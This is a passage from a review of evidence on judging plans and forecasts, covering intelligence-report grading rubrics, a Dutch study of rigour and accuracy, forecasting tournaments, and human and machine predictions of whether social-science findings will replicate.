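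Experts can't always predict a plan's results just because the plan is technical. The AI research ideas were highly technical, but experts still couldn't tell which would work, because that depended on experiments nobody had run. The methods in Wen and colleagues' pairs had also all appeared in published work, so other people had probably already weeded out the ones with obvious flaws.

Plans that depend on customers' tastes are hard to judge for a similar reason. Kerr and colleagues describe how the investment firm Union Square Ventures turned down Airbnb in 2009. Its partners admired the founders, but couldn't imagine air mattresses on living-room floors becoming the next hotel room. They couldn't have used expertise in software to work out how many travellers would disagree. The MIT mentors' weak results for consumer websites fit this explanation, but the mentors also judged business software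 poorly, and it depends less on fashion.

Execution seems to have mattered most in Nigeria, where an applicant's reasoning ability predicted survival better than 13,000 words about the business did. A plan gives little evidence of whether its author will manage staff well or keep going after a bad year. It may also be less informative than it appears, because a weak manager can write an excellent plan or pay someone else to write it.

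The evidence on feedback is mixed. The Canadian programme assessed more than 13,000 ideas between 1976 and 2000, but its staff learned what became of them mainly from newspaper articles they happened to find. They could still rank the earlier ideas well, so systematic feedback can't be essential for that. They were worse at calibration, and Åstebro and Koehler say that the staff's grades implied too high a chance of success. Regular reports of results ought to correct this sort of error.

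The clearest case of feedback improving discrimination is Wen and colleagues' model, whose accuracy rose from about 52% to 77% after it was trained on the results of 6,000 comparisons. Few human experts see so many plans alongside their results. But feedback can only help a judge use information that is in the plan or the application. McKenzie and Sansone trained several machine-learning methods on the results of about 800 businesses at a time, with up to 566 facts about each one, and found that they did no better overall than simple models using a few facts.

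When nobody can judge a plan well in advance, a small trial may be more useful than another opinion. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. It returns $100 on average, so it isn't worth funding. But suppose an early test has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. After a good result, the project is worth $1,000 on average, or $890 after its cost. After a bad one, the investor can abandon it. It is therefore worth paying up to $89 for the test, a tenth of $890. Venture funds work similarly, starting with small investments and putting more money into the companies that do well.

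## Grading the reasoning in a report and comparing it with accuracy

An intelligence service can't run a small trial of an invasion or an election to test its analysts' predictions. It may wait years for the result, and until then it can grade only the reasoning. The US intelligence rubric rests on the assumption that well-reasoned reports contain more accurate predictions, which very few studies have tested.

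### The American rubric

In 2004 Congress ordered regular reviews of intelligence reports against set standards. According to Bishop's *Benchmarking Best Practices* (2024), the law began with four standards. Intelligence Community Directive 203 raised the number to eight when it was issued in 2007 and to nine when it was updated in 2015.

| Standard | What the report should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Sourcing | Describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods |
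| 2. Uncertainty | Express and explain the uncertainty in its main judgements |
| 3. Distinguishing | Separate the intelligence from the analyst's assumptions and judgements |
| 4. Alternatives | Analyse alternatives |
| 5. Relevance | Address the reader's needs and the implications |
| 6. Logic | Argue clearly and logically |
| 7. Consistency | Explain whether its judgements have changed, and why |
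| 8. Accuracy | Make accurate judgements |
| 9. Visuals | Use effective visual information where appropriate |

An office under the Director of National Intelligence grades a random sample of reports each year. Two graders separately score each report on each standard from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent), then discuss their scores until they agree (Riehle, 2025, *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*). A third grader reviews the result. Individual agencies have similar schemes. At the Defense Intelligence Agency, the graders come from a different division from the report's author, and analysts see only the combined scores for many reports.

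The official graders leave out accuracy (standard 8) because it is so difficult to establish, and the rating guide gives no points for it. According to *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019), the guide replaces the usual four levels for this standard with three labels, "Unclear", "Conditioned" and "Unconditioned". These seem to describe how a judgement is worded, which a grader can see as soon as the report comes out. A report can therefore get full marks even if its predictions turn out to be wrong.

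The same office has sometimes checked accuracy on request but kept the results separate from the other grades. In a 2016 report that Riehle cites, 87% of the intelligence community's judgements about the future were rated accurate, compared with about 56% of those from the Office of Naval Intelligence. The grading office also classed 45% of judgements as unclear. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were, since an analyst who always predicts no change can be right most of the time.

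Earlier attempts to score accuracy had similar problems. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions and judged 25 correct, three wrong and eight "not yet proved incorrect". It admitted wording some judgements vaguely enough to leave a wide margin of error. It had also failed to predict the Berlin blockade and North Korea's attack on the South, and a count of right and wrong predictions leaves out such failures. An accurate warning of an attack can look wrong if the government acts on it and prevents the attack.

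### Box-ticking and the case for standards

The best-known criticism of the rubric came from the fifteen raters in the reliability study, who answered a survey and took part in a focus group after scoring. One theme in their responses, van Gelder reports, was that the rubric seemed to encourage "box-ticking", in which a rater looks for surface signs that a report meets a standard. To apply standard 3 properly, for example, a rater has to work out what the analyst is assuming, but a tired or bored rater may just check that the report labels some statements as assumptions, and give more points for more labels.

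Adding up the scores causes another problem. If each of seven standards is worth three points, a report that scores zero for logic can still earn 18 out of 21. Van Gelder discusses requiring a minimum score for logic, or multiplying the scores so that a zero on any standard would make the total zero. But multiplication would also give zero to a well-argued report that had no charts.

Josh Kerbel, whose criticism Riehle describes, worries more about how the standards affect analysts. He thinks that understanding complex events takes creativity, and that writing to a list of standards will make analysts less creative. His objection would apply even if every rater used the rubric perfectly.

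Supporters reply that the standards are meant to prevent familiar mistakes. Mark Lowenthal, a writer on intelligence, accepts that following them won't necessarily make analysis accurate, but says they can help analysts avoid pitfalls. Bishop similarly calls the standards necessary but not sufficient, and says they improve the worst analysis rather than the best. This is plausible, because an analyst who has to discuss alternatives is less likely to overlook an obvious one.

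If this defence is right, reports that break several standards should often be wrong, but reports with the very best scores may not be much more accurate than those with good ones. It would then make sense for graders to look for serious faults rather than reward every virtue. Van Gelder suggests starting each report with full marks and deducting some for each problem found, partly because this would be quicker.

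Settling the argument requires comparing the grades with what happened. Bishop writes that scores have risen steadily since the standards came in. Better analysis would raise them, but so would analysts learning what graders look for. Van Gelder describes an earlier study in which scores from the rubric broadly matched those his own research team gave by another method. That agreement doesn't help much, since both groups could share a bias.

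### Rigour and accuracy in 105 Dutch reports

Manger and van der Weide made this comparison with reports from a four-week course that all intelligence analysts in the Netherlands Armed Forces must take. The trainees worked on real security questions, first in groups and then alone, using only public sources. They wrote reports of about 3,000 words.

The course archive held 248 reports from February 2018 to March 2024. The researchers dropped 92 that described a situation without predicting anything, 30 whose deadline had not yet passed, 13 with no written report, 6 with no stated probability and 2 whose predictions depended on a condition. This left 105 reports.

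Two raters scored seven of the nine standards, for a maximum of 21 points. They left out consistency, because there were no earlier judgements to compare, and visuals, because the written reports had none. They also changed standard 8 to measure how well a report described the key factors behind the event rather than whether the prediction was right. The average score was 8.2.

After two rounds of practice, the raters marked ten reports independently and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84. They then divided the remaining reports between them, so most reports had only one rater. An alpha from ten reports is imprecise, and single raters in the larger reliability study were much less reliable.

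To measure accuracy, the researchers searched a news database to see whether each predicted event had happened. The trainees had expressed their predictions in words, which the researchers converted into numbers using the Dutch military's scale. "Likely", for example, means 60–90%, so it counted as 75%. About 30% of the events happened, so someone who said 30% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.21. The trainees did only slightly better, averaging 0.185.

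More rigorous reports tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between rigour and the Brier score was −0.36, negative because a lower Brier score is better. (A rank correlation uses the order of the values rather than their size.) At that correlation, the more rigorous of two reports would have the better Brier score about 62% of the time. With 105 reports, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.5.

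This correlation is much stronger than the 0.09 between NIH scores and citations, even though a single prediction is a very noisy test of a report. A trainee who correctly says an event has a 75% chance will still get a bad Brier score a quarter of the time. So either rigour matters a great deal, or something else has strengthened the correlation.

### Successes, failures and 50-50 judgements

The researchers also compared rigour in successful and failed predictions. They counted a prediction as a success if the trainee had put the event's probability above 50% and it happened, or below 50% and it didn't. This left out 25 reports that gave an "even chance", and the study's figures imply that the other 80 contained 63 successes and 17 failures.

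Successful predictions came from clearly more rigorous reports. The effect size was −0.50, on a scale where 0 means no difference and −1 means every failure scored lower than every success. This is equivalent to an AUC of 0.75, but with only 17 failures, the true AUC could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9.

Manger and van der Weide conclude that the relationship between rigour and accuracy is stronger when the 50-50 judgements are excluded, and they suspect that these judgements had weakened it. However, the two figures they compare, −0.36 with those judgements and −0.50 without them, are on different scales. If we count each success as 1 and each failure as 0, the rank correlation between rigour and success without the 50-50 judgements is about 0.35, almost the same strength as before. The study therefore offers little evidence that the 50-50 judgements weakened the relationship.

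When trainees gave an event an even chance, they described the uncertainty poorly, since only 28% of those events happened. Some trainees may have said 50% to avoid committing to an answer. The study also found that the 50-50 reports were less rigorous than the successful ones, with an effect size of −0.32. This finding is less secure, because the published test statistic implies an effect of only about −0.24.

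### The standards that did not track accuracy

Four of the seven standards (sourcing, distinguishing, alternatives and relevance) did not correlate significantly with the Brier score. The link between rigour and accuracy must therefore have come mainly from the other three standards, which were uncertainty, logic and the altered version of standard 8.

Each of the four has a possible explanation. Analysts may describe their sources vaguely for security reasons, which lowers their mark without making the sources worse. The trainees were writing for fictional customers, so relevance was hard to judge. Manger and van der Weide also suggest that considering alternatives may not help an analyst put the right probability on an event. But a study with a sample of 105 would miss a true correlation of 0.2 almost half the time, so dropping any of these standards would be premature.

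Events in 2021 may also have affected the results. The average rigour score that year was only 6.65, and 45% of predictions failed, about twice the overall rate. The researchers think that year's events were unusually hard to predict. If the course also happened to produce less rigorous reports in 2021 for an unrelated reason, combining the years would create a correlation between rigour and accuracy even if none existed within any year. In 2023, rigour was higher than usual but accuracy was no better. The study doesn't report correlations within single years, which would help to settle the question.

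### Could the raters have known what happened?

The Dutch study included a report only if the deadline for its prediction had passed, so the rigour scores are not strictly advance judgements. Because the predictions were about real security issues, raters might well have remembered what had happened.

The researchers scored rigour before they searched for outcomes, which would have kept the search itself from influencing the scores. But they don't describe trying to find raters who didn't know the outcomes or to check what the raters remembered. A rater who knows that a prediction came true may find the argument for it more convincing without meaning to.

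Knowing the outcome would probably affect ratings on some standards more than others. It would hardly change a rater's view of whether a report describes its sources, but it could easily change their view of whether the logic is sound or the key factors have been identified. In the Dutch study, ratings of logic and key factors tracked accuracy, but ratings of sourcing didn't. Hindsight could produce this pattern, but so could a real connection between good arguments and good predictions.

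The study is the most direct test of the American rubric against real events, and its results are encouraging. But hindsight may have exaggerated the correlation of −0.36, or it may have been weakened because most reports had only one rater and one prediction. The participants were also trainees who had all taken the same course, and experienced analysts may vary more in some ways and less in others.

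### Choosing the better-justified answer

Hindsight is less of a problem when raters judge answers to puzzles, because they won't have seen the results in the news. In *Measuring Quality of General Reasoning*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2022) gave teams of 5 to 21 people 48 hours to solve a set of problems and explain their answers. The 17 problems included answering logic questions, working out where a photograph was taken, and estimating the number of sweets in a jar. The teams wrote 279 explanations, which averaged 162 words.

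Raters then read a problem, saw two teams' explanations side by side and chose the one they thought was better justified. Nobody told them which answer was more accurate. The 218 novices were online workers with no special training. The six experts had studied logic or the psychology of reasoning at postgraduate level and had taught and marked logic courses.

When one answer was more accurate than the other, novices preferred the more accurate answer's explanation 68% of the time and experts 78%. They also chose quickly, in a median of about 9 seconds for novices and 14 for experts, although they had usually read at least some of the explanations before.

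The difference between 68% and 78% exaggerates the value of expertise, because the experts judged only nine of the 17 problems and those nine were easier for the novices too. The table compares the two groups on the same nine problems.

| Problem | Teams' average accuracy | Novices chose the more accurate answer | Experts chose the more accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual pattern | 94% | 100% | 93% |
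| Syllogisms | 90% | 83% | 88% |
| Critiquing an argument | 78% | 95% | 93% |
| Identifying an object | 75% | 64% | 85% |
| Reading comprehension | 75% | 75% | 84% |
| Drawing conclusions from data | 74% | 78% | 79% |
| Locating a photograph | 62% | 65% | 63% |
| Logical reasoning | 61% | 64% | 70% |
| Updating a probability | 7% | 55% | 45% |
| Average | 68% | 75% | 78% |

On these problems, the experts' advantage was only about three percentage points. (On the other eight, the novices averaged 59%.) The comparison is still imperfect because three novices but only two experts judged each pair. The experts did agree with one another more often, 81% of the time compared with 71% for novices.

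The experts did worst on the probability problem, where they chose the more accurate answer only 45% of the time. This is worrying, because a grader is most useful when most people get the answer wrong. But only one of the 15 answers was correct, so the result may depend largely on how well one team explained its answer. The novices also did badly on another argument-critiquing problem, which only they judged. Most of the teams got it right, but the novices chose the more accurate answer just 36% of the time, perhaps because the few wrong answers had persuasive explanations.

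Raters can do well on a problem that most teams fail. Only 17% of answers correctly identified the source of a document, but novices chose the more accurate answer 77% of the time. This may be because a source is easy to recognise once someone has found it. Marcoci and colleagues describe the same effect in the photograph problems, where a team member who finds the right street can convince the others by sending them a link to it. But the correct answer to a probability problem can look as arbitrary as a wrong one to someone who hasn't done the calculation.

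### Why forecasts are a harder test

All these problems had known answers, so raters could solve a problem themselves, or recognise the right answer when they saw it, and then prefer the explanation that led to it. Their choices may therefore show that they knew the answer rather than that they could judge the reasoning. Raters can't use the answer to judge a forecast, such as one about next year's election, because the outcome isn't known yet.

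Chance makes forecasts even harder. Sound reasoning from the facts leads to the right answer in a logic problem, but only to a good probability in a forecast, and an unlikely event can still happen.

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and one report gives it 60% while another gives it 80%. The 60% forecast is exactly right, but if the event happens, the 80% forecast gets the better Brier score, 0.04 compared with 0.16. A perfect judge of reasoning would choose the 60% report and seem wrong 60% of the time. The 60% forecast would reliably score better only over many such events, with an average Brier score of 0.24 compared with 0.28.

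Experts who score 78% on problems with known answers would therefore probably score much lower on forecasts. Still, the result suggests that people can tell something about an argument's quality from a short written explanation. To find out how much they can tell about a forecast, researchers need many predictions from each person, so that luck averages out.

### What accurate forecasters write

Forecasting tournaments, which the US intelligence community has sponsored since 2010, provide this kind of data. Participants give probabilities for hundreds of world events and often explain their reasons. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues used software to look for features of these explanations that correlated with accuracy.

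One feature was the use of a **comparison class**, a set of similar past cases that shows how often something tends to happen. Forecasters in one tournament were asked whether North Korea would launch a medium- or longer-range missile in the summer of 2019. One wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017, which gives a reader some basis for a probability.

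The other feature was **dialectical complexity**, which means weighing conflicting points of view. The researchers contrast it with piling up reasons for the same conclusion, and call this the difference between "howevers" and "moreovers".

The first study covered 485 online workers who had made 27,507 forecasts in a 2019 tournament, and the second covered forecasters in an earlier four-year tournament. The table shows the correlation between each feature and the forecaster's accuracy.

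| Feature of the explanations | 2019 tournament | Earlier tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The length of an explanation also correlated with accuracy (0.12 in 2019). Explanations that scored well on comparison classes and complexity tended to be long, but both features predicted accuracy significantly better than word count did. Giving many reasons for one conclusion (0.11) did not predict accuracy significantly better than word count.

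The higher figures from the earlier tournament may partly reflect differences between groups of forecasters. Some participants had received training that told them to use comparison classes and also made them more accurate. Others were "superforecasters", chosen for their past accuracy and placed in teams. Mixing these groups with untrained people working alone would strengthen the correlation even if the feature made no difference within each group. The 2019 figures don't have this problem because those forecasters all worked under the same conditions.

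All these correlations are between the average features of a person's explanations and their average accuracy. In 2019, forecasters had answered about 57 questions on average, and averaging over that many removes much of the luck. The correlation between one explanation and the accuracy of one forecast would be much weaker, so these features are more useful for choosing a forecaster than for judging a single report.

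The results are still relevant to the argument about the rubric. In the Dutch study, analysing alternatives was not significantly correlated with the Brier score, while in the tournaments, weighing conflicting views was associated with greater accuracy. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the Dutch study could easily have missed a correlation of 0.2, and listing alternatives is not the same as weighing them.

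The tournaments also partly support the box-ticking criticism. In the final year of the earlier tournament, forecasters could tick a box to say they had used a comparison class. Their answers correlated at 0.15 with accuracy, less than half the 0.33 for the software's scores of what they had written. Those scores were a rough measure, based on words such as "year", "average" and "last", and correlated at only 0.52 with human ratings.

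In the same year, the organisers told a randomly chosen group of forecasters that they would be judged on how well their explanations followed the training guidelines. This added about 21 words to each explanation but improved accuracy by only 0.04 standard deviations. Training improved accuracy about twice as much, and working in a team more than four times as much.

### A record of accuracy without grades for rigour

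Intelligence services can measure accuracy if their analysts state probabilities. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) studied reports that 15 Canadian government analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave most of their forecasts a numerical probability in internal drafts, but readers of the finished reports never saw these numbers. Two experts from outside the analysts' division later coded the outcomes.

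After the researchers removed forecasts that lacked a number or a clear outcome, 1,514 remained. The analysts' probabilities had an AUC of 0.94. Their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.24 for someone who gave the overall rate every time. The analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes, while the Dutch trainees' forecasts explained 24%.

The analysts chose what to predict, so some of their forecasts may have been fairly safe. One forecast was that neither of two countries was likely to start an offensive war in the next six months. But the AUC was 0.91 for forecasts that the experts considered harder. The excluded forecasts don't explain the result either. About 20% of the numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, and when Mandel and Barnes included these with partial scores, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. When they counted vaguely worded forecasts as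 50%, the score was 0.097.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they said, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes found that making every probability more extreme by a fixed rule would have reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and actual rates from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. They fitted and tested the rule on the same forecasts, so it might work less well on new ones. A grader who saw only the reasoning could not have found this fault, because detecting underconfidence requires comparing many forecasts with their results.

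Nobody rated the rigour of the Canadian reports, so the study can't show whether the best-reasoned ones were the most accurate. The US office has years of grades for reasoning but few checks on accuracy. It could check whether the predictions in reports it graded years ago came true. Graders who scored a report before the deadline for its predictions couldn't have known the outcome, which would remove the main doubt about the Dutch result. Many judgements would be too vague to check, but even a few hundred clear ones would provide a better test than any study so far.

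## Asking for a forecast instead of a mark

Many judgements in intelligence reports are too vague to check because the analysts didn't have to state a probability. To measure the effect, researchers compared 41 reports with a prediction market inside the US intelligence agencies, where several hundred regular participants bet points on world events. The reports were highly regarded, and each gave the agreed view of analysts from several agencies. The researchers turned statements from the reports into 99 questions for the market. They also asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and estimate the probabilities the reports implied.

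The readers often disagreed about what a report meant. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered, their probabilities were 50 or more points apart. The implied probabilities differed from what happened (0% or 100%) by an average of 42 points, and the market's by 30. The readers' own guesses, made before they opened the reports, were off by 37.

The market had newer information, because its questions opened between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. But its lead was no bigger for the older reports, and it was still nine points ahead when readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for recent events. The market also pooled forecasts from far more people, so the comparison can't show how much of its lead came from asking for numbers. It wasn't well calibrated either, as only four of its 15 forecasts between 60% and 80% came true.

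The analysis in the reports may have been better than their conclusions. In 37 cases, a reader finished a report and moved their own probability away from the one the report implied. This made them more accurate in 32 of those cases.

### Two different questions

A forecast is an estimate of how likely a plan or piece of work is to succeed, which can differ a lot from a mark for how good it is. A careful experiment on a surprising idea may deserve a high mark with only a 30% chance of working, and a dull study of something obvious may deserve a low mark even though it is almost certain to work. A reviewer who gives one overall mark has to decide how much the chance of success should count, so two reviewers who agree about that chance can give very different marks.

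A forecast also needs a defined outcome and a deadline, so it can turn out wrong in a way that a mark can't.

Asking people for a forecast doesn't make them good at forecasting. The *BMJ* editors had a clear question with a deadline when they guessed citation counts, but all ten did worse than they would have by giving the most common answer every time. Forecasts of whether published findings will replicate have done much better.

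### Three ways to get a probability from a group

A replication repeats a published study with new data. It usually counts as a success if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

The simplest way to forecast whether a finding will replicate is to survey people. Each person states a probability, and the organisers average the answers, giving someone who is guessing the same weight as someone who knows the field well.

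In a **prediction market**, people trade contracts that pay one token if the finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% will want to buy at any price below 0.60, and buying pushes the price up. Confident people can bet more, which gives them more influence. The final price serves as the group's probability, although it also depends on how much money people have and how willing they are to risk it.

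With only a few dozen traders, there may be nobody to trade with, so organisers use a program that always offers to buy or sell. A common rule sets the price at

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-n/b}}$$

where n is the number of contracts traders have bought, minus any they have sold back, and b controls how hard the price is to move. Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 0.50. A trader who believes the chance is 60% can buy 41 contracts for about 22.6 tokens, which moves the price to 0.60. On average she expects to get back 0.6 × 41, or 24.6 tokens, for a profit of 2. Any further contract would cost more than she thinks it is worth, so she makes the most by moving the price to her true belief and stopping there.

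The third method is a structured group discussion. The repliCATS project at the University of Melbourne uses a version called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each person reads the paper and privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability. The group then sees and discusses everyone's estimates and reasons. Afterwards each person privately gives a second set of estimates, which a formula combines. Nobody has to agree, which should reduce the pressure that made members within each NIH panel converge on scores that other panels didn't share.

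### Markets on 103 findings

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined the forecasts from four large replication projects in psychology, economics and other social sciences. The forecasters, mostly academics, could read the original papers and the replication plans, and they answered a survey before they traded. The data cover 103 findings, about half of which replicated.

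If a price of at least 0.50 counts as predicting success, the markets correctly predicted the outcomes of 75 of the 103 findings (73%). The survey averages correctly predicted 68 (66%), a difference that could be due to chance. The correlation with the outcome was 0.58 for the markets and 0.56 for the surveys. The markets' correlation is equivalent to an AUC of roughly 0.84, far above the 0.54 for NIH percentiles.

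Both methods were too optimistic. The average market price was 63% and the average survey answer 61%, while 49% of the findings replicated. The forecasters' predictions of failure were therefore more reliable than their predictions of success. In the markets, three of the 31 predictions of failure were wrong, compared with 25 of the 72 predictions of success.

The markets' main advantage over the surveys was their more extreme probabilities, which made the average error slightly smaller (38 points compared with 42). About 65% of the improvement from trading came in the first hour, and the last trades added mostly noise. Market prices and survey averages correlated at 0.85, so a funder with little money would lose little by running only the survey.

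A much simpler method did as well as the markets at separating findings that would replicate from those that wouldn't. It uses the original study's *p-value*, the probability of getting a result at least that strong if there were no real effect. Gordon and colleagues found that about 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Their figures imply that predicting that only the first group would replicate would have been correct for 75 of the 103 findings, the same number as the markets.

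The markets still correlated more strongly with the outcome than the two-group rule did (0.58 versus 0.46). The rule treats all the findings in a group alike, and traders were better at ranking the findings within each group. But traders could also see the p-values, so much of their success may have come from reading the statistics.

### The SCORE programme

The largest test of such forecasts is SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It began in 2019, involved 865 researchers, and took claims from 3,900 social-science papers published between 2009 and 2018. One team, Replication Markets, used surveys and prediction markets, while the repliCATS team used its group discussions.

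*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares the two teams' forecasts with the results of 37 replications. Each method had a median AUC of 0.76. The markets classified 27 of the 37 findings correctly (73%) and the group discussions 25 (68%). With so few replications, the true AUC for either method could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9.

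Higher figures appeared in the press release. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives success rates of 76% and 78%, and describes them as coming from the "best performing metric" for each method. The study reports a range for each method as well as a median, and these are the tops of the ranges. (The press release also seems to have swapped them. It lists repliCATS first, but 78% was the top of the repliCATS range and 76% the top of the markets' range.)

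The median is a fairer figure than the best result. *repliCATS-SCORE*, which describes the project's data, lists 38 ways to turn a group's answers into one probability. Someone who tries many methods on 37 findings and reports the best one will get a flattering result partly by luck. The repliCATS results ranged from 59% to 78%, or from 22 to 29 findings forecast correctly. Someone who has to choose a method before seeing the outcomes should expect a result nearer the middle.

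The New York Times (2026) reported that SCORE's experts were correct about three-quarters of the time across 132 replications. If that figure does apply to all 132, it is more reliable than the one based on 37 replications.

### When the forecasters know less

Expertise seems to matter less for these forecasts than one might expect. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) tested forecasts about research that scientists had posted online early in the pandemic, before peer review. The forecasters were 88 beginners, all American undergraduates, and 98 more experienced people, mostly graduate students and researchers. The experienced group scored almost twice as high on a quiz about statistics and research methods. Both groups used the IDEA protocol.

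After discussion, the beginners classified 69% of claims correctly and the experienced forecasters 61%. On a measure that used the full probabilities, the two groups were almost equal. The experienced group knew more about methods but had no special knowledge of most of the topics, which included Italian humour during lockdown. So the study is weak evidence about how well specialists in those topics could do.

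Neither group did well. Only 29 claims had replications large enough to count, and 19 of those succeeded. The experienced forecasters were right less than 66% of the time, which is what they would have scored by predicting success every time.

A separate team ran a prediction market on the same claims and set each starting price from the original p-value. The starting prices classified 22 of the 29 claims correctly, and the final prices classified 20 correctly. A difference of two claims could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the traders improved on the p-values.

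*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of whether well-known findings in social psychology and decision-making would replicate. Students at the University of Hong Kong carried out the replications, and an average of 40 to 48 people traded on each one. Market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.43, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.75, which is close to the SCORE result. The survey's correlation was only 0.26. Both methods predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes correctly, and both were again too optimistic. Market prices implied that 70% of the findings would replicate, but 57% did.

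The market's Brier score was 0.22 and the survey's 0.24. Someone who knew nothing except that 57% would replicate would have scored about 0.245. (The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and in eight cases success depended on several results at once, which made the forecasts harder.)

The table compares the three sets of markets with someone who knew which outcome was more common and predicted it every time.

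| Market | Findings | Market correct | Commoner outcome every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pooled projects | 103 | 73% | 51% |
| Classic psychology findings | 28 | 64% | 57% |
| COVID-19 preprints | 29 | 69% | 66% |

The markets did better each time, but their lead was large only in the pooled projects. Some of the variation in their lead is chance, since one extra correct forecast adds more than three points in the two smaller studies.

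Laypeople can also predict replications to some extent. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a psychology PhD, some of them first-year psychology students, judged 27 well-known findings. Those who read only a short description were right 59% of the time, so even non-experts can learn something from how plausible a finding is. Others, who were also told how strong the original evidence was in words such as "moderate", were right 67% of the time. The 27 findings came from two of the four projects that Gordon and colleagues pooled, and the markets in those two projects predicted 80% of the findings correctly. The markets had the advantage of combining many people's opinions, so the gap between them and the laypeople doesn't measure the value of training.

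### Forecasts by machines

If software could forecast replications, it could check far more papers than people can. SCORE paid three teams to build such systems. One filled a prediction market with trading programs, and the others drew on features of the papers or the structure of their arguments. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report that the systems matched the general spread of human judgements modestly well, but couldn't tell findings that replicated from findings that didn't.

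The teams had designed the systems to predict what human experts would say about a paper. They had many human judgements and few replication results. A system like this can learn how confident experts usually are without learning which findings are true.

In the Center for Open Science's competition, teams could learn from past replication results and use large language models. For each claim, they received a sentence or two stating the result, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. The median AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round, whose results the Center published in November 2025, to 0.66 in the second, and the share of correct classifications rose from 51% to 63%.

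One likely reason for the improvement is that the organisers released the results of the first 132 claims before the second round. The second-round claims came from the same programme, so the teams had much better examples to learn from. The third round, whose results came out in August 2026, used claims from a separate project on health behaviour. That may have worsened the models' calibration, because a model trained on one kind of study may predict the wrong replication rate for another.

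Tyner reports that the best second-round models did as well as or better than earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison. The organisers still want much better results, and said after the second round that a practical tool would need Brier scores consistently below 0.20.

Another approach lets people and programs trade in the same market. *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chocolate Lobster, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a review whose first author uses a pseudonym, describes one such experiment from April 2023. The programs were trained on 402 past replications. They traded on 30 new findings, five from each of six fields, either alone or with some of the 97 researchers who took part.

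The mixed markets had the smallest average error in sociology and political science. In psychology, the mixed market's error was 52 points, compared with 38 for people alone and 50 for predicting 50% every time. Markets with only programs did better than mixed ones in marketing and education. Chocolate Lobster and colleagues point out that five findings per field are too few to rank the methods. They also noticed that the programs, trading alone, predicted success for all 30 findings, at prices between about 0.62 and 0.76. Because the programs never predicted failure, doing better than them is weak evidence that mixed markets work.

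### What counts as a replication

All these results depend on how researchers decide whether a replication succeeded. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), SCORE's main report on replication, applied 13 criteria to its results from 164 papers. The share that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. It was 49.3% by the usual criterion, a significant effect in the original direction.

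The lowest figure comes from asking whether the original effect falls within the replication's margin of error. Many findings fail this test because the replication found a real but smaller effect. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. The highest figure comes from testing for an effect in the original and new data combined. This makes success more likely, because the original study had already found an effect.

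How well calibrated a forecaster appears depends on the criterion for success. An average forecast of 50% is almost perfectly calibrated by the usual criterion, 21 points too high by the strictest, and 25 points too low by the most generous. The criterion also affects how hard it is to meet the target of 0.20 for a useful Brier score. If 74.8% of findings succeed, someone who reads nothing and says 75% every time scores 0.19, which meets the target.

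Different criteria also count different findings as replicated. The correlations between pairs of criteria ranged from 0.20 to 0.98, with a median of 0.51. At that median, forecasts that matched every result by one criterion would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the results by another. Organisers therefore need to set the criterion before anyone makes a forecast, as they did for the markets.

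Even with a fixed criterion, one replication may be inconclusive. López-Nicolás (2026) reanalysed SCORE's data and found that, at typical sample sizes, an original study and one replication often contain too little information to tell whether the replication succeeded. After combining each pair of studies and correcting for likely bias in the original, the paper reports evidence of some effect in 59% to 81% of pairs, depending on the method. So some of the findings that "failed" are probably real but small effects, which may partly explain why forecasters seem too optimistic. A forecaster who considers whether an effect exists will give a higher probability than one who considers whether the next study will detect it.

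A successful replication also doesn't mean that a paper is sound in other ways. SCORE checked whether other researchers could get the same result from the same data, and whether the result held under other reasonable analyses. According to a summary by the Center for Open Science, an analysis by Abatayo and 85 co-authors found that the programme's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another. A good forecast of replication is therefore a poor substitute for a judgement of a paper's overall quality.

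### Why these forecasts do better than grant scores

The forecasts of replication had AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.84 in the larger studies, while NIH percentiles had an AUC of 0.54 for predicting citations. Several differences between the two tasks could explain the gap.

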